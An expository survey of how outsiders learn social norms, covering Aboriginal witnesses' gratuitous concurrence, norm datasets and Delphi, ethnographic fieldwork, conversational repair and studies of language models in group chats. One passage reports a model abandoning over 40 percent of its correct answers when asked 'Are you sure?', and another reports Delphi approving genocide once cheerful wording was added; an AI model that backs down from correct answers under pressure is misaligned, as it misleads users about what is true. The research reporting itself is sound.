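### Gratuitous concurrence in Australian courts

In 1993 the Queensland Court of Appeal found that the murder conviction of Kina, an Aboriginal woman, was a miscarriage of justice. Her lawyers had never learned what she had to say in her defense, and none of them had training in communicating with Aboriginal people. The judges cited cultural, psychological and personal factors.

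Questioning can also produce agreement that suits one side. In May 1994 six police officers drove three Aboriginal boys, aged 12 to 14, to Pinkenba, a deserted outer suburb of Brisbane, and left them there. Prosecutors charged the officers with deprivation of liberty, but a magistrates court cleared them (Donnelly and Greenhill, 1995, *Queensland 'justice' fails Aboriginal kids again*). Eades later analyzed the boys' cross-examination and told QLS Proctor that accepted court procedure had allowed questioning that ended up legitimizing the police's actions. The case helped persuade her that teaching lawyers about cultural differences was only part of what was needed. Concern about the case also led the state's Criminal Justice Commission (1997) to publish a report on language and culture in the courts.

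Gene Gibson's case shows how hard it can be to isolate the effect of gratuitous concurrence. Detectives interviewed Gibson, a young Pintupi speaker from a remote desert community, for almost three hours without an interpreter, and he made admissions about a killing. A judge ruled the interviews inadmissible, but Gibson still pleaded guilty to manslaughter. He had spent nearly five years in prison when an appeal court quashed the conviction in 2017. Tulich, Blagg and Hill-de Monchaux (2017) report in *Miscarriage of Justice in Western Australia* that the court found he had a tendency to gratuitous concurrence, limited English and severe cognitive impairments, and that it attributed his readiness to agree largely to the impairments.

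Not all Aboriginal people answer this way. In 1992 Eades thought very few speakers of Aboriginal English could switch fully between Aboriginal and mainstream ways of communicating. She now says the number has grown significantly, and that those who can switch are unlikely to show these patterns in court.

Judges therefore have to decide whether the pattern applies to a particular witness. In one Western Australian trial, the judge stopped lawyers from putting leading questions to an 18-year-old Aboriginal witness from Perth and warned the jury about possible misunderstandings. In 2004 an appeal court overturned the convictions, two to one, because it thought the judge should have allowed the leading questions. The appeal judges noted that the witness lived in a suburb, had done well at school and spoke no Aboriginal language. Eades considers these poor indicators, and would have asked whether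 he grew up mostly among Aboriginal people. Two of the judges also noted that he had disagreed with some questions, sometimes vigorously. That seems better evidence, because it shows he could say "no" under pressure.

The idea has since reached commercial law. In 2022 the Federal Court ruled against a company that had sold insurance by telephone, partly to people in remote communities. One customer, a Yolngu grandmother, already had funeral insurance when the company sold her two more policies. According to Holley Nethercote's *Unconscionable conduct and sales incentives* (2022), she said the salesman spoke "really fast, like a train" and carried on before she could think how to answer. The University of New England's *Dr Diana Eades* describes this as the first civil case to recognize gratuitous concurrence and accept that minimal answers may sound like agreement without amounting to consent.

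### What people write and what they say

Written questionnaires remove the questioner's voice and some of the pressure to answer quickly. Linguists who study politeness often use a discourse-completion task, which describes a situation and leaves a blank for what the respondent would say. A researcher can give hundreds of people the same situation and change one detail at a time.

People may not say in conversation what they write on a questionnaire. In 2003 the linguist Andrea Golato compared how German speakers replied to compliments in recorded conversations and on a questionnaire based on situations from those recordings. No one in the recordings simply answered "danke" ("thank you"), but some respondents wrote it on the questionnaire. A textbook writer who relied on the questionnaire would have taught learners a reply that the recorded speakers did not use.

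The written answers may still be good evidence of what people consider proper, since respondents have time to think and don't have to put anyone at ease. "Danke" may be what German speakers think one ought to say, in which case the questionnaire recorded a norm, while the conversations showed what people usually do. It may equally be a phrase that comes to mind only when there is a blank to fill. Comparing the two sources can't settle this; a researcher would also have to find out how people react to a plain "danke" in conversation.

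### Rules of thumb from paid workers

AI researchers have collected written statements of norms on a far larger scale. For Social Chemistry 101 (Maxwell Forbes and colleagues, 2020), paid workers read short descriptions of about 104,000 everyday situations from sources such as Reddit forums and an advice column, and wrote about 292,000 "rules of thumb", each combining a judgment with an action. For someone who runs a blender at five in the morning, a worker might write "It is rude to make loud noises early in the morning." Workers also recorded details such as how many people would probably agree with the rule.

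A rule of thumb usually leaves out the conditions under which it holds. The rule against making loud noises early in the morning, for example, doesn't apply in a bakery. In *NORMBANK*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) tried to collect these conditions. They gave workers a setting and a behavior, and asked when the behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected. The workers answered with situational constraints, such as a person's role or age, the time of day, the country, or what else the person is doing. For example, drinking coffee in a café is normal for a customer but not for a barista at work.

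Constraints can also interact. Ziems and colleagues point out that it is usually okay to drink soda while working, and okay for a waiter to drink soda, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. A collection that stored only the two general rules would lead to the wrong answer about the working waiter.

The researchers took 129 settings from existing databases and used the language model GPT-3 to suggest roles and behaviors for each. The workers, all in the United States, then chose constraints from menus or typed in their own, producing about 155,000 norms. A small language model trained on part of the collection chose the right label for about 75 percent of the norms in a held-out part, which contained only pairings of setting and behavior that the model had not seen.

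### Delphi

In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a language model meant to judge almost any action. They trained it on about 1.7 million judgments from Social Chemistry 101 and several other datasets. A user could type in an action and get a short verdict such as "It's rude". Human evaluators agreed with more than 90 percent of its verdicts on test questions.

Members of the public soon found worse ones. Delphi rated genocide acceptable if the user added that it would make everybody happy. Ziems and colleagues give less dramatic examples. Delphi rated yelling inappropriate, although people yell on roller coasters, and did the same for asking someone about their sex life, which doctors do at routine checkups. These two errors resemble those of raters who have to imagine the missing context, because a system that must judge a bare phrase tends to give the answer that fits the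 most typical situation. The genocide error has a different cause, since no context was missing and a few cheerful words were enough to reverse the answer.

Researchers had begun to change the approach by 2022. ClarifyDelphi generated a question about missing context before the judgment, and NormSage used a language model to extract norms from dialogues and check them. General-purpose language models have since made a separate system like Delphi largely unnecessary because they can answer many questions about familiar norms directly and take into account a long description of the situation.

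### Are these collections interview data?

Social Chemistry 101 and NormBank share the most basic limitation of interviews. The workers reported what they thought people should do or would expect, and nobody checked whether anyone enforces it. Like any interviewer, the researchers also influenced the answers through the way they asked. In NormBank, workers picked 69 percent of the constraints ready-made from the menus. Ziems and colleagues take this as a sign that the menus covered most of what workers wanted to say, but Frake would probably have wondered how many of those distinctions the workers would have drawn without a menu. Workers also earned a bonus for each additional constraint, which gave them a reason to add conditions they might not have mentioned in conversation.

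Gratuitous concurrence is a less likely problem in NormBank. Its workers could not simply agree, because they had to describe circumstances in which a behavior would be acceptable and others in which it would not. They also had no face-to-face relationship with the questioner to protect.

Other weaknesses would be easier to avoid in an interview. Ethnographers normally ask people about their own community, whereas NormBank's workers could write about any country. One worker wrote that Cambodians normally honor their ancestors at Cambodian New Year, but another, apparently unaware of the custom, marked it as unexpected. When other people checked a sample of NormBank's entries, they judged only 55 percent fully correct. Some of the rest may be mistakes, but others may be accurate reports of customs the checkers did not share.

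NormBank's labels also combine obligation with likelihood, which an outsider needs to keep apart. Ziems and colleagues wanted to describe observable patterns and avoid prescribing conduct, so they defined "expected" as either required by duty or very likely, and "unexpected" as either forbidden or very unlikely. Using the café's left-hand door would be "unexpected" whether the regulars had banned it or the door merely stuck. An interviewer could separate the two cases by asking whether anyone would mind.

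## Watching what people do

An interviewer who asks the regulars whether anyone would mind relies on them to know the answer and to give it. Sometimes they don't know, because nobody has noticed the pattern, and sometimes they have a reason to say something else. A researcher who watches what people do depends less on their descriptions, but still has to decide which actions count as the same and work out why people do them.

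### Living among the people one studies

In participant observation, a researcher lives in a community for a long time, often a year or more, learns its language, and joins in everyday life while taking notes. Taking part produces evidence that watching alone would not. For example, a researcher who helps with a feast and sits in the wrong place will probably learn that it was wrong. The researcher also hears what people say when they aren't explaining things to an outsider, and is present when something goes wrong.

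Living among people can cast doubt on a reasonable-sounding explanation. Among the Rungus of Borneo, who clear their farm plots by cutting and burning, families that have moved house usually say they wanted better land. Appell (1973) reports in *The Distinction Between Ethnography and Ethnology and Other Issues in Cognitive Structuralism* that the real reason was quite often to escape malevolent spirits that were making the family ill. Families kept quiet about this for fear that mentioning the spirits would draw them to the new house. An interviewer could have asked many questions about land without learning of the illness, which a neighbor would have known about.

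A long stay also shows how well a stated rule predicts what people do. On Rotuma, whoever controls a piece of family land has a duty to let any member of the kin group with rights in that land use it. Howard found this principle almost useless for predicting who got to use land. To predict whether someone would be allowed to cut copra (dried coconut, the island's main source of money), it helped to know whether that person was a near relative and had asked humbly or made a demand. The principle became important later, when people defended their claims, and it could be decisive in court. A newcomer who learned it in an interview could therefore have used it to justify a claim, but would still have needed to learn how to ask for permission.

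### Sampling behavior

Fieldnotes tend to overrepresent events that were memorable or happened near the fieldworker's house. To correct for this, some researchers draw up a random list of times and households, arrive unannounced and record what each person is doing at that moment. The anthropologist Allen Johnson did this in the 1970s among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon. After several hundred visits, the share of people who were gardening gives a fair estimate of how much of their time people spend gardening.

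The newcomer to the café with two doors always arrives at ten, so has never seen the baker's driver, who comes at six. Visits at random times would include some early mornings. If customers and staff use the left-hand door for 5 percent of their entries, a random sample of 200 entries will include about ten through that door, and the estimate will usually be within three percentage points of the true figure. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but it doesn't show whether people avoid the door because it is banned, out of habit, or because it is awkward to use.

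Counting can also uncover patterns that no informant could report. In a statistical analysis of Rungus behavior, Appell found that eldest daughters were more likely than their sisters to accept a new husband's sexual advances without first protesting, and more likely to live in a different village from their mother. The Rungus did not recognize any difference between eldest daughters and their sisters. Since nobody expects eldest daughters to behave this way, these patterns are regularities rather than norms.

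Anthropologists have disagreed about how much such findings are worth. The linguist Kenneth Pike coined the terms "etic", for descriptions in an observer's categories, and "emic", for descriptions in the members' own categories. Pike thought researchers should start with an etic description and gradually replace it with an emic one. Harris (1976), in *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction*, objected that patterns in behavior are worth studying in their own right and may contradict what people say about themselves. That is a good reason to record behavior separately when trying to explain why people live as they do. But an outsider who wants to avoid offending the members also needs to know their categories.

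### The observer's paradox

People may act differently when somebody is watching. Linguists want to know how people talk when nobody is systematically observing them, but they can find out only by systematic observation. Labov called this the observer's paradox.

Researchers can reduce the effect in several ways. A fieldworker who stays for a year becomes less of a novelty. Labov recorded groups of friends, who tend to talk to one another and pay less attention to the microphone. He also asked people whether they had ever been in serious danger of being killed, because someone caught up in such a story is less likely to monitor their pronunciation. Cialdini and colleagues hid from the drivers in their parking garage. Hidden observers avoid influencing people, but they cannot ask them for consent beforehand or question them about what they just did.

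In 1962 Labov found a way around the paradox in three New York department stores. He asked employees where to find something he knew was on the fourth floor, and listened for the r's in "fourth floor". He then pretended not to have heard, so that they repeated the answer more carefully. None of the 264 employees knew they were being studied. At Saks, the most expensive store, 62 percent pronounced at least some of the r's, compared with 51 percent at Macy's and 20 percent at S. Klein, the cheapest.

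When they repeated their answers, employees at Macy's pronounced the final r more often, coming close to those at Saks. Labov concluded that most of them were aiming at a pronunciation they did not usually use. So behavior that changes under attention can still be useful data, because the direction of the change suggests what people think others approve of. If a café regular heads for the left-hand door, notices the newcomer watching and switches to the right, that is better evidence of a norm than a hundred people going in on the right without thinking.

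### Two censuses of Truk

Two observers can also record much the same facts and disagree about what they have seen. The best-known case comes from Truk, now called Chuuk, in the western Pacific. Goodenough took a household census there in the late 1940s, during the fieldwork for *Property, Kin, and Community on Truk*. Another anthropologist, John Fischer, took a census of the same community about three years later. Both classified married couples by where they lived.

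Goodenough counted nearly three-quarters of couples as matrilocal, living with the wife's family. Fischer counted only a little more than half as matrilocal and almost a third as patrilocal, living with the husband's father. Goodenough's figures would lead an anthropologist to call the community matrilocal, while Fischer's suggest that couples could live with either spouse's family.

Some couples had presumably moved between the two censuses, but Goodenough thought the main problem was how the couples had been classified. In "Residence Rules" (1956), he argued that both men had sorted couples into categories that anthropologists use to compare societies. The Trukese chose where to live by their own criteria, not by ones that, in a passage Appell quotes, "exist only in the heads of the anthropologists".

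The same household can fit two residence labels. MicSem, a Micronesian research organization, describes a family estate where a senior woman lived with her married daughters, their husbands and their children in two or three houses that shared a cookhouse. Suppose her son marries and brings his wife home instead of joining her family. The couple now live with his father, so a census taker could reasonably write "patrilocal". But the father lives there only because he married in. The estate belongs to the mother's lineage, which traces descent through women and includes the son. Anthropologists use "avunculocal" for couples who live with the husband's maternal kin, typically his mother's brother, so that label fits too. We can't tell from either label whether the son wanted to be near his father, his lineage or its breadfruit trees.

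Fischer's 1958 reply also dealt with how censuses should classify residence. Appell later suggested that the problem was instead with terms such as "patrilocal", which describe where people are located, when anthropologists should be studying their relationships. Harris insisted on explicit procedures that other observers can repeat, which suggests a third remedy. If Goodenough and Fischer had agreed on written definitions beforehand, their figures would probably have been much closer. That would have made the count reliable, but the definitions might still have drawn distinctions that meant nothing to the people they were counting.

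Howard concluded that, before counting, fieldworkers should find out whether members see a difference between moving in with the groom's father and moving in with his mother, or between sharing a house and building one next door.

### Why a count does not contain the rule

According to Appell's summary, Goodenough's 1951 monograph had already made the more general point that such figures add up the results of many decisions at one moment but do not show the rules people applied in making them.

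On an imaginary island, 70 of 100 couples live with the wife's family and 30 with the husband's. The rule may be that couples should live with the wife's family unless it has no land to spare, which is true of 30 of the wives' families. Or it may be that they should live with whichever family has more land, which is the wife's in 70 cases. Both rules would produce the same totals. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find couples where both families have land to spare but the husband's has more. Under the first rule, these couples would live with the wife's family, and under the second, with the husband's. There may also be no norm at all, and couples may simply live where they can grow the most food.

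Statistics are still useful for testing a proposed rule. Howard thought anthropologists should begin by counting individual choices and use the results to test possible principles, with the aim of eventually predicting nearly every choice. But even perfect prediction would not show that people disapprove of the alternatives. Inverse constraint learning, which infers unstated restrictions from behavior, has the same problem.

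### Children who see rules everywhere

Young children often infer what everyone should do from what one person does. In an experiment published in 2011 by the psychologists Marco Schmidt, Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello, three-year-olds watched an adult do something unfamiliar with some objects. The adult never said that this was the right way, but acted either as though it were a well-known thing to do or as though making it up. Children who had seen the adult treat the action as well known were more likely to object when a puppet later did something else. In 2016 Schmidt and colleagues reported that three-year-olds would enforce a rule they had inferred from a single action, even when the adult had given no sign that a rule existed.

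One action cannot establish that a rule exists, so these children will sometimes be wrong to infer one. The inference may still be sensible for a three-year-old, since so much of what adults do with familiar objects follows some convention.

Children also copy steps that plainly achieve nothing, such as stroking a jar with a feather before opening it. Psychologists call this over-imitation. Children might believe the feather helps open the jar, or they might think this is how one is supposed to do it. Ben Kenward and colleagues found in 2011 that most five-year-olds did not call a useless step necessary, although most did call a useful one necessary. This fits the second explanation better, though the children may also have assumed the step had a purpose they didn't know.

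Their copying is also selective. In a 2016 study by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues, which Wynn and colleagues cite, preschoolers copied fewer useless actions when copying meant a material loss. A child who then drops the useless step but still does what is needed is at least weighing one against the other.

### Newcomers that copy everything

Wynn and colleagues wanted to know whether language models are selective in this way. In their "Reading the Room" debates, members refused to share their reasoning with a newcomer model that broke a hidden rule. The newcomer first watched the members and then increasingly had to take part, a little like an ethnographer. The models debated 50 exam questions, with three rounds on each. The rules included starting every message with "gramblix", using a check mark and staying under 30 words.

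The newcomer was Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and the two members were copies of GPT-5 Nano. With only a memory of past debates, both Gemma and the much stronger Claude Sonnet mostly failed. But the newcomer's instructions did not mention a hidden rule. They told it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others were unwilling to engage. So these models may have been unable to work out the rule, or they may not have looked for one.

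Wynn and colleagues then added four kinds of component that looked for patterns in the debates and edited the newcomer's messages. The simplest rewrote each message to resemble the members' messages. The other three first wrote a description of the rule. One did this by comparing the members' messages with ones the members had refused to answer, and another by estimating what each member believed. With Gemma 4 31B running the component, the newcomer followed the rule about 69 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent when either Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 Nano ran it.

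Newcomers did best when they only had to insert a symbol or fixed phrase, and very badly when they had to use a word an exact number of times. In one setup, Qwen3 8B followed a rule to open with "gramblix" in 62 percent of messages, but followed the same rule with "zorbax" in less than 2 percent. Since only the word differed, the model was probably not relying on a general ability to notice how members began their messages.

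In the most revealing test, individual members had quirks that nobody enforced. For instance, the group might require a smiley face, while one member also wrote everything in lowercase and another liked exclamation marks. An attentive newcomer could have told the quirks from the group's rule, because members without a given quirk still took part in the discussion. NormGym, another test of norm learning, also includes an irrelevant behavior.

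The newcomers that were best at following the rule also copied more quirks, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the rule. In one case, the rule was to include a lightning bolt. The component's description included it, but also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required, and gave each a purpose in organizing the text. In another, the rule was to include a star, but the component instead treated "velmish" as required in every message. Components that took refusals into account copied somewhat less, but the problem remained.

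To give copying a downside, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. They told both the newcomer and the component about the limit. A newcomer that copied a sonnet would have little room left for the exam question or the required symbol. Accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply in nearly all the setups, and with Gemma 4 31B each fell by more than half. The preschoolers in Keupp's study copied less when copying had a downside, but these systems apparently kept copying and lost the benefit of what they had learned.

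Wynn and colleagues take this as evidence that current models imitate without working out which behavior is a norm. That conclusion is too strong for the simplest component, because its instructions were to make each message consistent with the patterns in the members' conversations, and those patterns included the quirks. The component that compared members' messages with refused ones is a fairer test, because its instructions asked for the smallest rule that would explain the difference. But the refused messages would often have lacked both the quirks and the required symbol, so the comparison did not clearly show which of them was required.

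The choice of models also limits the result. Claude Sonnet appeared only in the memory-only condition, and the components that copied quirks ran on much weaker models. The strongest models of late 2026 might be more selective about what they copy. No children took part in the debates, and leaving out a pointless step with a toy may be easier than picking one required symbol out of several pages of argument.

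Wynn and colleagues propose that future systems consider whether members would have refused a message if it had lacked a particular feature. A newcomer already taking part can find out by leaving out "velmish" once and seeing whether anybody answers.

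## Watching how people correct one another in conversation

A newcomer who drops a habit to see whether anybody minds may wait a long time for a reaction. In conversation, reactions come every few seconds, because the next speaker shows how they understood the last remark. Conversation analysts study recordings of ordinary talk, down to pauses of a few tenths of a second, and much of their work is about what people do when something goes wrong.

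### Who signals the trouble and who fixes it

Repair is how people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) is the classic account, based on tapes of English conversations. It uses "repair" rather than "correction" because often there is no mistake to correct, as when someone is searching for a name. Many obvious mistakes also go uncorrected.

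Signaling a problem and fixing it are separate steps, and either the speaker or the hearer can take each one.

| Who signals | Who fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | "It opens on Monday, no, Tuesday." |
| Speaker | Hearer | "It opens on, oh, what day is it?" "Tuesday." |
| Hearer | Speaker | "It opens on Monday." "Monday?" "Tuesday, sorry." |
| Hearer | Hearer | "It opens on Monday." "Tuesday, I think." |

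Speakers make most corrections themselves, partly because they get the first chance. They can break off in mid-sentence or add a correction just after finishing. Hearers nearly always wait until the speaker finishes, and often leave a slight gap that gives the speaker another chance. When hearers step in, they usually just point to the problem, even if they know the right word. In one recording, Ken mentioned a "waiter", Al asked "Wait-er?", and Ken said "Waitress, sorry." In another, a boy playing water tag counted "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". The other children let him reach ten, and two of them had to query the "eleven" before he changed it to "seven".

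Schegloff and colleagues called this a preference for self-correction, using "preference" to describe a pattern in how talk is organized, not to make a claim about what people want. Moerman (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in a Tai Conversational Corpus*, found matching results in three dialects of Tai.

### What the next turn shows

Suppose the newcomer to the café with two doors asks a regular, "Do you ever use the left-hand door?" and the regular answers, "No, no, I always go round." The newcomer only wanted information, but the regular seems to have heard an accusation and denied it. That would be odd if nobody minded which door people used. Had the regular said "Only when it's raining", the question would have passed as curiosity.

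The newcomer tries again: "No, I mean, is it quicker?" The regular says, "Oh! It is, if you can stand the looks."

The newcomer's second attempt is an example of third-position repair, in which a speaker discovers a misunderstanding from the other person's response and then clears it up (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026, *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*). The misunderstanding taught the newcomer more than a straight answer would have, because a plain "no" could have meant either that the door was sticking or that there was a ban.

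The regular also gave this evidence without having to describe a rule, something many people do badly. But it is only one reply, and this regular may be a nervous person or may have quarreled with the owner about something else. People can also pretend to misunderstand, so a reply shows how someone chose to treat a remark, which is usually but not always how they understood it.

### Repair in twelve languages

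An outsider could hardly use such evidence if every community handled trouble in its own way. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, compared informal conversations among families and friends in 12 languages from eight language families, including Lao, Russian, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. Their 48.5 hours of recordings contained 2,053 cases in which a hearer signaled trouble, about one every 1.4 minutes. The count excludes problems that speakers fixed without being prompted.

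In all 12 languages, hearers used the same three kinds of signal. They could give an open signal that didn't specify the problem ("Huh?"), ask about one part ("Who?") or offer a guess for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?"). They tended to choose the most specific signal they could. The estimated chance of an open signal was 39 percent in good conditions and 78 percent when there was noise.

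A newcomer can therefore expect to recognize repair almost anywhere. But these were relaxed conversations among people who knew one another well, so they don't show whether a newcomer may ask for repair. In Córdova, where elders expected the young to listen, a young man who kept saying "Who?" to understand a story might have broken a rule.

### Correcting conduct

Most repair has nothing to do with norms of conduct. If the newcomer mentions coming in on the left and a regular says "Huh?", the regular probably didn't hear. "On the left?" is harder to interpret, because it could be a check on what was said or a reproach. Schegloff and colleagues noted that people often use and understand such signals as a sign that disagreement is coming. What is said next usually helps to show which was meant. If the newcomer says "Yes, on the left" and the regular goes on to something else, the regular was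 probably just checking. If the regular adds "Well, I suppose it was raining", that is an excuse for coming in on the left, which implies that doing so needed one.

An apology shows that the speaker thinks something calls for one, though the offence may be as trivial as the wrong word Ken said sorry for. An apology that nobody prompted is better evidence of a norm than one that follows a stare, because the speaker may have learned from the stare only that someone was annoyed. A listener who replies "That's all right" accepts that there was something to forgive, while one who asks "What for?" doubts it, unless they are just being kind.

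Excuses can show where a norm stops applying. If regulars accept "I had my hands full", then people with full hands are probably exempt from using the right-hand door. If people who come in on the left tend to give a reason, while those who come in on the right never do, the newcomer learns that using the left-hand door calls for an explanation.

People sometimes correct each other within an ordinary reply. The newcomer says, "I asked the waitress for the bill", and the regular answers, "And did Marta bring it?", replacing "the waitress" with a name without interrupting the conversation. The Kwak'wala consultant who repeated the end of a linguist's sentence with a different marker did much the same. The regular may use the name only because they know Marta well, so the newcomer should notice whether other customers use it too.

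Silence alone is weak evidence, since it can mean that someone approves, doesn't care or didn't hear. It becomes much stronger evidence when somebody remarks on it. "You didn't say good morning" shows that a greeting was expected, and from whom.

Polite correction is easy to miss. When hearers in the recordings corrected someone, they often presented the correction as a guess ("You mean narrow?"), added "I think", or made a joke of it. Schegloff and colleagues explain that someone who understood a remark well enough to correct it could have replied to it instead, so a correction tends to sound like disagreement. An outsider who listens only for "That's wrong" will hear few corrections and may conclude there are few rules. Some people will also say nothing at the time and gossip later.

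Adults seem to correct children more openly than they correct one another. Schegloff and colleagues suggested, from limited material, that this might extend to anyone who is not yet competent at something. If they were right, a newcomer may at first get blunt corrections that members would never give one another, and should write them down before they stop.

### Hidden norms in simulated group chats

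Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, tested how language models respond to this kind of correction. They put one model at a time into a group chat with three or four participants played by another model. The group followed a norm that nobody mentioned to the newcomer. In one setting, students responded to bad exam results with dark one-liners, so a sympathetic message would have been out of place. If the newcomer broke the norm, the others reacted. The newcomer could send a message, add a reaction to someone else's message, or stay silent. Six models each went through 1,000 episodes of up to eight turns.

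Jacniacki and Bilski defined "repair" as any apology, retraction or change of style within three turns of a sanction. Claude Opus 4.7 made a repair in 84.3 percent of the episodes in which the group sanctioned it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 79.7 percent. The other four models ranged from 57.6 percent, for Mistral Medium 3.1, to 71.9 percent. Across models, the repair rate was 80.4 percent after a direct callout but only 61.4 percent after mocking imitation. People also miss jokes at their expense, and the study included no human newcomers, so we don't know whether they would have done better.

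A model can apologize without identifying its mistake. In the experiment by Lachenmaier and colleagues, models solved math problems and then responded to challenges such as "Are you sure?" After that question, a DeepSeek model abandoned more than 40 percent of its correct answers to solvable problems. GPT-4o abandoned less than 1 percent, but it kept more than 70 percent of its wrong ones. A model that backs down whenever anyone objects would score well on SCENE's measure of repair.

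Jacniacki and Bilski also checked whether the newcomer learned by example. They counted how often the others had demonstrated the norm before the newcomer first broke it, and what share of the newcomer's later actions broke it again. More demonstrations correlated with fewer later breaches for Claude Opus 4.7 (−0.33) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.24), but the other four models showed no clear relationship. An easy norm could produce this pattern without any learning, because a model would break it late, after many demonstrations, and seldom break it again, though easy norms should have affected the other four models as well.

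The clearest failures came from the models' default behavior. Jacniacki and Bilski paired opposite norms, so that one group might use first names and another titles. Models complied 99.3 percent of the time when the norm was informal address and 64.3 percent when it was formal. A test with only first-name groups would have made them look excellent at noticing how people address one another. They also followed norms of detailed answers 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 81.7 percent for norms of brief ones.

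The chats were synthetic, short and in English, with one norm at a time, whereas real groups have many that overlap or conflict. Gemini 3 Flash generated the scenarios, played the other participants and judged the results, which may have biased them toward Gemini 3.1 Pro. By its labels, the sanction took the planned form in only 71.6 percent of episodes with a breach. Jacniacki and Bilski suspect that this mostly reflects how the judge labeled sanctions, but the mismatch makes the gap between callouts and mockery less certain.

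### Asking before getting it wrong

A newcomer can avoid some corrections by asking first, though people do not ask every time they are unsure. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 people chose replies to questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" They were more likely to ask what the customer wanted when the customer's taste was unclear and the list was long. When the list was short, uncertainty made them more likely to name everything on it.

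The researchers explain this by expected regret, which is how much a person stands to lose by acting now instead of with full information. Let a perfect answer be worth 1 and a useless one 0. If the bartender's best guess about the customer's taste is wrong with probability ε, guessing is worth 1 − ε on average. If reciting the whole list costs δ, reciting is worth 1 − δ. The better of the two falls short of a perfect answer by

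expected regret = min(ε, δ)

When ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.4, the regret is 0.4, and a quick question may well be worth asking. If a shorter list reduces δ to 0.1, the regret falls to 0.1. In a second experiment, people were slightly more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

Chatbots may initiate clarification less often than their users partly because of the assistant's role. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) reports that in logs of chatbot conversations, users initiated clarification in 6 percent of their turns and the models in 2 percent. In a separate set of conversations where a person played the assistant, that person also did so in only 2 percent, although the tasks differed.

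*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) compares people and models at the same points in a Minecraft building game. Human builders rarely asked what an ambiguous "that" referred to. Instead, they placed some blocks and said "like that?", which was an easy way to invite a correction. They did ask about the task, for instance whether to repeat a pattern. Models asked more about ambiguous words and less about the task.

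A model that recognizes an ambiguity may not ask about it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could often identify ambiguous questions when told to look for them, though they also called many clear ones ambiguous. When models were simply told to answer, even those that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5 percent of ambiguous questions.

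Newer models vary widely in how often they ask for clarification. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for a user, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0 percent of information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent, while no other model exceeded 5 percent. Only 24 percent of the models' questions were about something the user had left out, and 53 percent were about a requirement the user had already stated. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports rates from 1.7 to 44.5 percent and attributes the differences mainly to the model. In *AM-Bench* (2026), the harness (the software that runs a model and gives it tools) mattered more than the model. Agents asked at a rate of 26.6 percent in one harness and 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the others.

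Models may also get fewer corrections than a human newcomer would. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI. Users do often correct chatbots, but they have more to correct when a partner misunderstands more often.

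In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had one partner describe 12 baskets so that the other could put them in order. Pairs of people improved from 80 percent accuracy to over 90 percent across four rounds. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85 percent and then fell sharply. Some of those people asked GPT-5.2 clarifying questions at first, then apparently decided it was no use and gave up, so their later silence didn't show that they had understood.

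## Watching sanctions, disputes and breaches

When nobody corrects someone, an outsider may not be able to tell whether there is nothing to correct or people have given up trying. An outsider learns more when somebody complains openly. In a quarrel, people say what happened, why it was wrong and what they want done about it, and their neighbors have to decide whether to back them. Researchers study actual disputes and violations, called trouble cases, to find out which rules a group enforces.

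### Disputes among the Cheyenne

In 1933 E. Adamson Hoebel, a graduate student in anthropology at Columbia, wanted to study the law of the Plains Indians. Twining (1973), in *Law and Anthropology*, describes the skepticism Hoebel met in his department. These societies seemed to have nothing that deserved to be called law, and their members could not or would not state their customs in general terms. Hoebel took the problem to Karl Llewellyn, a professor at the university's law school, who pointed out that every society has disputes. Hoebel could study how people settled them without first deciding whether to call the result law, and without relying on anyone's statement of the rules.

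The two men later wrote *The Cheyenne Way* (1941). Hoebel did almost all the fieldwork, mostly collecting memories of nineteenth-century disputes, while Llewellyn spent only ten days among the Cheyenne. The book compares three ways to discover a group's law. A researcher can ask what people ought to do, describe what they usually do, or look for cases of trouble and find out what people did about them. Llewellyn and Hoebel thought trouble cases were the safest guide. People may profess an ideal that nobody acts on, and watching everyday life when everyone conforms doesn't show whether anyone would object to a departure. In a dispute, somebody has objected, and the researcher can see whether the objection had any effect.

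In one of the book's best-known cases, a man named Wolf Lies Down was away when a friend took his horse to go to war, leaving a bow and arrow as a sign of who had it. Wolf Lies Down said nothing for a year. When the horse still hadn't come back, he went to the Elk Soldiers, his military society, and they sent for the borrower. The friend returned the horse and offered a second one. The Elk Soldiers then announced a new rule that nobody was to borrow a horse without asking, and said they would whip anyone who tried to keep one.

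An observer who left after eleven months would have concluded that a friend could take a horse without asking. That was roughly true, within a limit that nobody had yet needed to set. A trouble case may therefore create a rule as well as reveal one, and a researcher should ask whether people would have stated the rule the same way before the dispute.

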